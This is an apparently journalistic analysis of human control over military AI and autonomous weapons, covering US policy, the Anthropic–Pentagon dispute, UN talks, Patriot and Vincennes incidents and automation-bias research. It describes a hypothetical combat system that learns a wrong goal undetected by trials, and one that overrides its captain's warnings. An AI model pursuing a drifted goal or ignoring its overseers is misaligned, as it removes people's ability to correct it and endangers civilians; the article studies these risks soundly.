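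The definitions set no minimum standard. They don't specify how quickly a correction must take effect, or how testers should establish that a system's internal behaviour serves the objectives it was given. The memorandum leaves some of that to agencies, which it orders to research both properties and to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. It also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine has no obvious place in it.

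Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see the memorandum as "a dramatic break" and that it emphasised the right things about testing and controllability. The memorandum's effect on weapons depends mostly on its instruction to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

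### Who sets a system's limits?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, raised a question of authority over the phrase "any lawful use". Anthropic supplied Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used it in operations against Iran, according to NDTV. The company wanted to keep two restrictions in its contract, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons.

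Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for them and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Because it had built the model, the company could claim to know its weaknesses better than a customer did. It did not oppose military AI in general, and it offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous systems more reliable.

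Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose. They objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do within the law. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily change a company's terms of use. A restriction that seems reasonable in an office could also stop a commander during an operation, when there is no time to negotiate an exception.

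In late February 2026, after talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise government systems. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither settled who should decide what an AI model may do in a weapon.

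OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. Its published terms bar the Pentagon from using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. These terms add little to the directive, despite sounding similar to Anthropic's restriction, because the directive requires human judgement and deliberately stops short of requiring human control.

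The White House later wrote the government's position into NSPM-11. The memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary exceptions. The rule protects a commander from a supplier who withdraws a system during a war or quietly changes what it does. But if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in service, it would have to persuade the government to act before anyone could turn the model off.

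### Congress has not settled the matter

Congress could write some of these rules into law through the annual defence bill, but its two chambers have struggled to agree on one for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that an attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July. Democrats voted against it, and their leader cited military action against Iran and the size of the bill. The bill had probably not become law by the end of November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill from that month, still referred to the defence bill by its Senate number.

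The House bill would set up a programme to report, track and fix incidents and weaknesses involving the Pentagon's AI. This could be important for catching odd behaviour that no single unit would notice. A ship's crew might dismiss a strange choice of target as a sensor fault, but an analyst with reports from twelve ships might see a pattern. The House committee also wanted a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

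The Senate committee approved its own text in June by 18 votes to 9. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* lists the text's provisions, including a department-wide system for using AI agents and permission to create a separate military command for autonomous systems. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as more rigid, with many new reporting requirements.

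The Pentagon is going ahead without waiting for either of them. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and his planners want it ready for its first operations by October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the planners expect the secretary to delegate the authorities he already has.

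### Other countries and the talks in Geneva

Britain's position is close to the American one. In 2022 its defence ministry ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It did not promise real-time supervision, and gave the example of a hypersonic missile attack on a ship, in which the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. NATO's 2021 AI principles, much like the Pentagon's, include a commitment to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

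China has supported a ban on only a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover very little, since few armed forces would want a weapon they could not aim or stop. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

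The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would go much further. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and it would restrict the rest. The restrictions in the committee's 2021 proposal include limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate, and a requirement that people can supervise it and intervene in time. Under such a treaty, the patrol ship's defences could probably still operate away from civilian traffic, but a drone that hunted infantry would be prohibited.

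States have discussed such proposals since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States has argued in these talks that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

At the convention's review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties compromised early on 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

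Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this outcome a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. Unlike the earlier discussions, the mandate gives the experts something definite to write. But the countries that opposed a binding text can use the consensus rule again when the two years are over.

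### Nuclear weapons are a special case

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it included no way to check compliance.

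The word "informing" makes the American commitment broader than the two leaders' joint one. Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, was interpreting satellite data, a step that comes before any decision to launch. If software did his job, a president could still satisfy the 2024 statement by making the final decision. The American policy would also require a person somewhere in the process that produced the warning, at least if that step was critical.

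### Changed objectives and unchanged software

NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing a change in a system's objectives, because its definition of steerability covers the ability to direct a system towards the objectives people choose. But it has no provision for finding out whether the system later pursues other objectives. Directive 3000.09 deals with behaviour and modifications. It requires a way to switch off a weapon that does something unintended, and new tests when engineers alter the weapon or its surroundings change enough to warrant them.

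Some international texts describe the danger more directly. The fifth feature in China's definition, evolution beyond human expectations, could include a weapon that learns a new goal, though the definition refers to functions and capabilities rather than goals. An American-led political declaration of 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024, asks governments to check that systems that keep learning in service have not lost critical safety features. After the Geneva conference, the Red Cross warned that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The Red Cross gave this as a reason for new rules, since no treaty yet deals with it.

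A goal can also turn out to be wrong without anyone altering the system. Suppose engineers trained the patrol ship's combat system to protect the ship, but it learned to shoot down anything flying towards the ship. In trials every approaching aircraft was hostile, so the two goals produced the same behaviour and the system passed. The navy has changed no software and the system has learned nothing since, so no modification triggers a new senior review. The duty to monitor the system might lead to new tests when the ship moves to a strait with civilian traffic, if somebody recognises that the traffic matters. Otherwise the navy may discover the wrong goal only when the system targets an airliner. The directive requires that people be able to switch the system off, but by then it may already have fired.

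## What is gained and lost when the machine acts and a person can only veto?

Switching the patrol ship's combat system from approval to veto saves time, and in a missile attack a few seconds may decide whether the ship survives. But the captain must accept that the system will sometimes fire on something harmless before anyone can object. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends largely on how many of the system's mistakes the operator would have caught.

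### How long a person has to decide

A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. If it flies five metres above the water, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects it at roughly 27 km. At 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, the missile reaches the ship 90 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it takes 30 seconds.

The operator can use only part of this time. Suppose the combat system needs ten seconds to confirm that the radar has found a real object and identify it as a missile, and an interceptor takes ten seconds to hit after the order to fire.

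| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 27 km | 90 s | 30 s |
| Detection and identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's launch and flight | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 70 s | 10 s |
| Left if the ship needs time for a second interceptor | 60 s | 0 s |

These figures are generous because they assume the last interceptor can hit the missile just as it reaches the ship. Real crews have also been slower. When the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an Iranian airliner in 1988, its first missile left the launcher 17 seconds after the crew turned the firing key and flew for another 21 seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Those 38 seconds are longer than the faster missile's whole flight. In the about two minutes before the launch, one operator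 pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, while an officer kept pressing the wrong buttons in the authorisation sequence.

A veto doesn't give the operator more time to think, but the ship is still defended if time runs out. If the system fires as soon as it has identified a contact, the operator can veto the shot only while the interceptor is in the air. Some weapons allow this. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that operators of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can abort a missile in flight. The patrol ship's operator would have less than ten seconds to do so.

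When several missiles arrive together, a crew has less time to deal with each one. John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, is generally pessimistic about people supervising automated weapons. But he accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that tried to control each shot, and that defending against such a salvo clearly requires a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can interfere with it.

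### Jamming and crowded screens

When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. Rescues on this scale give armed forces a strong reason to take people out of aircraft. But an operator on the ground needs a radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. In Ukraine, where drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate is already routine.

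A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack cannot attack if it loses its link to the operator. A drone that attacks unless the operator vetoes it can carry on. However, the veto travels over the same link, so jamming leaves nobody able to stop the drone just when the enemy is trying to confuse it. Designers can make the drone break off whenever it loses the link. The operator can then veto any attack the drone carries out, but the drone can no longer attack while it is jammed.

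Autonomy could also let one person direct many vehicles. CSIS argues that only software can shrink the crews of three to six people who now run a single attack drone in Ukraine. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, each of which proposes an attack every five minutes. The operator needs 20 seconds to check each proposal and can keep up, because one arrives every 30 seconds. With 20 drones, a proposal arrives every 15 seconds, and the operator keeps falling further behind.

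A veto arrangement would let the drones attack without waiting in a queue for approval while their targets moved. But the operator could check only 180 of the 240 attacks the 20 drones would propose each hour, so one in four would go ahead unchecked. Even an operator who never made a mistake could catch only about three quarters of the drones' errors.

### When is it worth waiting for consent?

The patrol ship's captain can compare the two arrangements by estimating the average harm that each would cause. Requiring approval is better when

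(1 − p) · f · c · W > p · d · L

The left side is the harm that approval prevents. A contact is hostile with probability *p* and harmless with probability 1 − *p*. The machine wrongly engages harmless contacts at a rate *f*, a person catches a share *c* of those errors, and each wrongful engagement does harm *W*. The right side is the harm that approval causes. Waiting for consent adds a chance *d* that the ship fails to stop a real attack, and that failure does harm *L*.

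An operator with a veto would also catch some errors, so strictly *c* should count only the extra errors a person catches when the machine has to wait.

Suppose the combat system would fire on 2% of harmless contacts, waiting adds a 10% chance of failing to stop a real attack, and the captain considers destroying an airliner as bad as losing her ship. The two risks are then equal when about one in six contacts is hostile. In a crisis, perhaps 2% of the contacts the system has to judge are hostile. The share might be 10% in open war, partly because airlines have stopped flying nearby, and half in a massed attack.

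| Situation | Hostile contacts | Errors a person must catch for approval to be better |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2% | More than 10% |
| Open war | 10% | More than 56% |
| Massed attack | 50% | More than 500%, which is impossible |

If the operator catches 80% of the system's errors, the captain should require approval both in the crisis and in open war. If the operator catches 30%, she should require approval in the crisis but let the system act subject to a veto in the war. If the operator catches only 5%, waiting for approval isn't worthwhile in either. In a massed attack, even a perfect operator wouldn't justify the delay. The same is true in the crisis if waiting makes failure almost certain, as it might against the missile that leaves no time for a second shot.

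The percentages in the last column also depend on how bad the captain considers each outcome. If she thought destroying an airliner was twice as bad as losing the ship, they would all halve.

The captain also has to rely on an error rate measured in trials. Suppose a goal change raises the true rate from 2% to 20%. In open war, an operator would then need to catch only about 6% of the errors to make waiting for approval worthwhile. But the captain would still be using the old figure, so she might choose a veto arrangement when she most needed to require approval.

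### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot's operators approve attacks in its semi-automatic mode and can only veto them in its automatic mode. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

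That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step. The Army came to trust this mode, although analysts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots hit. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

In the worst Patriot failure of the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, never fired at a Scud that killed 28 Americans, so its operators had nothing to veto. A 1992 government report, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, blamed a software error that made the tracking less accurate the longer the system ran.

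The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot units when they invaded Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called the units' missile defence a substantial success. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But they also shot down two coalition aircraft, in airspace where the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

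The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The system sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The Patriot crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

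The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing failures. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

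The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

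Commanders then tried to add a human check. Crews left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, near Karbala, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars. By his account, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. When the first launcher became ready, it fired. The interceptor, searching for the missile, instead hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

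In Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, an officer removed the last human check without realising it. Neither account suggests that adding people made the system's errors much easier to catch.

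After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, tightened the rules further by barring the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking permission to be practical, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

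*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, reports that the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements. The system's error rate could still be very low, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a system that is nearly always right will fire some of its few shots at them.

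The captain's inequality also works with totals. If a missile let through and an error are equally harmful, and waiting would have let through 10% of the nine missiles, requiring approval was better if a person could have caught more than 45% of the two errors. The required share would be lower if the Patriots made other errors that their crews caught, since those would also count. The public reports do not give the number of such errors.

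The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot crews needed more involvement and control. Hawley agreed that soldiers should make the final decision, but he doubted that putting them at the console would be enough. In his experience, officials would claim that a weapon was under human control when this meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console. He thought a system was fully automated in practice if its crew had too little training to question it.

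The Patriot's crews had good reason not to question the system. Tests before the war had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but their training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on rote drills. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their exercises. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

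### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Twenty years before the invasion, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that engineers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever the engineers could not automate, including noticing when the automation fails and taking over.

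A person who takes over from a failing machine needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But people lose skills they don't practise. The Army said in a 2003 briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

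Watching for rare events is also difficult. In experiments that began during the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank dial once a second and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and slightly more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work when she says that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if little is happening. That is a strong claim, given that the volunteers still noticed nearly three double jumps in four. But they saw about a dozen double jumps every half-hour, while a Patriot crew might wait weeks for a dangerous error.

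The psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found a larger effect in 1993, when they gave people other work to do. Their volunteers carried out two tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system missed a fault. They caught about 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them.

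On the patrol ship in open war, catching 82% of errors would favour approval, while catching 33% would favour a veto arrangement. Both figures come from volunteers in a simulation, not from people supervising a weapon. Trained crews may catch a larger share, but they may also catch a smaller one, because a weapon would fail far less often than the simulated system did. The experiment shows that the share of errors a person catches depends on what else they are doing and on how the machine has behaved so far.

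A person who notices that something is wrong also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had one minute. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the shootdowns, described a crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The battery that shot down the Tornado also had no direct data link to its headquarters, so its crew could see little of the wider air traffic.

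Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more information into account, the person can't check in real time whether it has followed its rules correctly, only whether the result seems acceptable. Paying more attention would not solve this problem. The person may also be inclined to accept the result, a tendency called automation bias, which matters even more when a machine only gives advice.

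These effects can cancel out improvements in the machine. Suppose engineers halve the combat system's error rate, from 2% of harmless contacts to 1%. If the operator used to catch 80% of the errors, the ship wrongly engaged 0.4% of harmless contacts. If the operator now trusts the better system and catches only 30%, the ship wrongly engages 0.7%. But if the error rate falls below 0.4%, the ship will be safer than it was with the original system, even if the operator catches nothing.

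Bainbridge considered several remedies, most of which had drawbacks. Alarms can direct an operator's attention, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Simulators can keep skills fresh but can't reproduce unknown faults. Deliberately making the machine fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, which would be easier in a chemical plant than in a missile battery. More than three decades later, Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator, concluded in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the problems she identified remained.

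*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers shouldn't treat variation in what people do as a defect to remove, since most of the usual remedies work only because people adapt. This is a fair criticism of research that records only what people miss. Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983, was useful because he didn't follow the system's output. But the Patriot crews had little chance to adapt, because they had learned to follow drills and had about a minute to act.

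### People can misread correct data

On the USS Vincennes, the crew made the mistake, and the machine did not contribute to it. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after the radar first detected it, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

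The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and flying at about 380 knots when the crew fired. But as the airliner came closer, a crew member reported that it was descending, and three others supported him. Several later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Aegis recorded it above 12,000 feet and was transmitting the correct figure to other ships at the time.

The crew probably first mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of an identification signal. The airliner was transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use, but one operator also saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Department of Defense suggested that his equipment, still pointed at the airport, had picked up a different aircraft. Once someone had announced an F-14, few people questioned it. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers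 raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, a narrow focus on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

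Fogarty's report also says that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was less sure that the altitude mattered. He pointed out that the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Depending on the rules its designers had written, an automated system might have held its fire because the aircraft was climbing, or fired because it was unidentified and getting close.

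The case shows that the captain's inequality assumes people only filter out the machine's mistakes. That assumption holds if the crew can only accept or refuse shots the machine proposes. If they can also fire on their own initiative, she has to subtract the wrongful engagements they add from those they prevent. A crew that caught half of the system's errors but made as many new ones as it caught would not reduce the total number of errors.

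The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado needed to trust their system less, while the crew of the Vincennes needed to pay more attention to theirs. Telling operators to be more sceptical would help with the first mistake but could make the second more likely. Operators need a way to tell when the system is wrong, such as independent information about the contact and enough time to use it.

### When the machine can ignore the warning

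An operator who can only advise the system prevents an error only if they notice it and the system acts on their warning. If the operator notices 80% of the errors and the system acts on half of the warnings, the operator prevents 40% of the errors. The share may be lower, because whatever led the system to misclassify an airliner may also lead it to discount the warning.

The best argument for letting the system override an objection is that operators sometimes object when the machine is right. If they stopped many justified shots and few wrongful ones, a system that weighed their objections against its other information could protect the ship better than one that always obeyed. The crew of the Vincennes shows that such operators are possible. But this argument assumes that the system gives objections the right weight and still pursues the captain's objective.

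The captain keeps some authority even then. She decides whether to enter the strait and whether to switch the system on. If the system reliably respects limits she set in advance, she also decides where it may fire and for how long. She still commands the crew and is still responsible for what the ship does.

Once the system is running, though, the captain can no longer give it binding orders. She can only advise it, as staff officers in a normal headquarters advise a commander, and it may act against her advice. An officer can normally take back authority delegated to a subordinate, but she has to wait until the system has finished. Her warning may go into the ship's records, where it would prove that she foresaw the deaths and could not prevent them.

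How much command a captain gives up to an autonomous system depends on how long the system runs and how much it can choose in that time. Most torpedoes cannot receive instructions after launch, but nobody thinks that a captain who fires one has surrendered her command, because she has picked the target and the torpedo will soon hit it or run out of fuel. A ship that selects its own targets for three months would leave her with much less command. If someone aboard can still cut the power to the ship's weapons, the crew have a veto, though a slow and crude one.

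If the system's goal has changed to shooting down anything that flies towards the ship, a warning that one contact is an airliner would give it no reason to hold fire. Nobody aboard would have the power to order it to stop, so it would not have to resist an order deliberately.

### Does competition force everyone this way?

Some strategists think armed forces will have to accept such arrangements. If one side's machines act in two seconds and the other's wait 20 seconds for a person, the slower side loses, so each side tries to remove its people first. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine contains a similar warning. CSIS argues that the United States can't match what Russia is learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine "by deliberating".

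Speed is a strong reason to move from approval to a veto, at least for missile defence. It is a much weaker reason to remove the veto too, because a veto takes no time unless somebody uses it. The patrol ship's combat system fires just as quickly whether or not its operator has the power to stop it.

Other pressures could still push armed forces to remove the veto. An enemy might send false stop orders, or nervous operators might stop too many justified shots. Jamming is probably the strongest pressure, because a drone that has to keep working when its radio link is jammed can't receive a veto.

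Mistakes are a disadvantage in a competition too. A force that shoots down its own aircraft loses crews and the trust of its allies. After the two Patriot shootdowns, the United States moved towards more human control in the middle of a war, even though this slowed its missile defence. It could take that risk because Iraq was a weak opponent with few missiles. A country under heavy attack might have chosen differently.

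Ukraine is a harder test because two determined opponents have been fighting a full-scale war there for more than four years. CSIS still describes a typical strike by either side as one in which a commander decides whether to attack. This shows that intense competition has not yet forced commanders out of that role, but it doesn't prove that either side will keep them in it, since the only reason they remain may be that the software isn't ready.

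CSIS expects people to move from approving attacks to supervising them, but it does not recommend limiting them to an advisory role. It wants the American armed forces to experiment with autonomy in exercises, where they could learn how the systems fail without giving up the veto in combat. Before sending drones through jamming, commanders could still limit where and for how long each one may attack, since a drone can follow those limits without a radio link.

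## If the system only advises, who is really deciding?

When the patrol ship's combat system can only advise, it can't hurt anyone unless a person acts on its advice. The captain still may not have full command, because her decisions can be no better than her information, and most of that information may come from the system. This is a problem even if the system pursues exactly the objective she gave it and no other, and makes mistakes only because of bad data or limited ability.

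### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The subordinate recommends one, and the superior can always overrule him. If she knows which project is best for her, she picks it. Otherwise, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing without information would probably lead to something worse. In that case he has real authority, even though she has given up none of her rights.

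The model also shows how much checking is worth her while. Suppose the best project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate finds his own favourite with probability *e*, and on average that favourite is worth a share *α* of *B* to her. If she finds the best project herself, she gets *B*. If she relies on him, she gets *αeB* on average. Finding out for herself is therefore worth

(1 − αe) · B

and she investigates only until a little more effort would cost more than it adds.

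A combat system whose goals match the captain's exactly has an *α* of 1. If the system finds the best response 80% of the time, working out the response herself is worth 20% of *B* to the captain. If the system finds it 98% of the time, that value falls to 2% of *B*, so she has a tenth as much reason to check. A sensible captain therefore gives more real authority to a better adviser.

Superiors also check less when they oversee many subordinates or have to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior facing an urgent decision will approve a subordinate's proposal without looking into it if the two have close enough interests.

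The model is too optimistic about machines in one respect, because it assumes that a subordinate who has learnt nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing. A combat system that has misread a radar echo may rank it just as confidently as one it has read correctly. The model also assumes that subordinates put in less effort if they expect their superior to overrule them, which gives her a reason to overrule them less. This may not apply to machines, in which case the captain can overrule the software as often as she likes without reducing its effort.

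### How advice narrows a decision

Suppose 60 contacts are within range of a patrol ship's radar, and the combat system displays the four it scores as most dangerous. The captain can decline to shoot at any of them, but she is unlikely to consider the other 56 unless somebody looks for them.

For each of the four contacts, the system lists the weapons that could stop it. Its engineers built it to allocate weapons, so it doesn't suggest turning the ship away or radioing an aircraft. It ranks the possible airliner second, with a score of 0.9. The score measures how closely the contact resembles the threats in the system's data, but a tired officer may read it as a 90% chance that the contact is hostile.

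The system also affects how long she has to decide. Its engineers may have made it wait for several radar readings before raising an alarm, to avoid false alarms from seagulls. If a contact is 60 seconds away when the radar first detects it and the system waits 40 seconds before raising the alarm, she has 20 seconds left. She still has every right she had before, but the system has shaped what she sees, which options she considers, which seems most urgent and how carefully she can think about it.

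The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a scene in 2026 that combines most of these pressures. At 2:47 in the morning, a commander receives a recommendation from an allied country's AI model to strike a target, with a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence team the commander has never met has spent 16 hours piecing together the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander improvises a procedure, asks each side a question, and approves. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

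The commander could have refused, but finding a reason to refuse would have meant noticing in 90 seconds something the team had missed in 16 hours.

Human staff narrow a commander's choices too. An officer who briefs an admiral on three options has discarded others, and may have put a favourite first. However, the admiral can ask what the officer left out, and over time learns which officers exaggerate. Officers also tend to make different mistakes, whereas the same software on twelve ships is likely to make the same mistake on all of them.

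### Why people follow wrong advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

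The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Yet overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They handled about eleven more events correctly when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. The aid was therefore useful if all mistakes were equally harmful, but it made things worse if the mistakes people made when it failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the rest. On a warship, shooting down an airliner could easily be that much worse than responding slowly to a routine contact, though a good combat system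 should fail much less often than this aid did.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A captain who says she is sceptical of her combat system may still do what it recommends.

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to the screen made no measurable difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it didn't reduce the number of events they missed. The second crew member looked at the same screen and had arithmetic problems to solve, so a second person with different information might still help.

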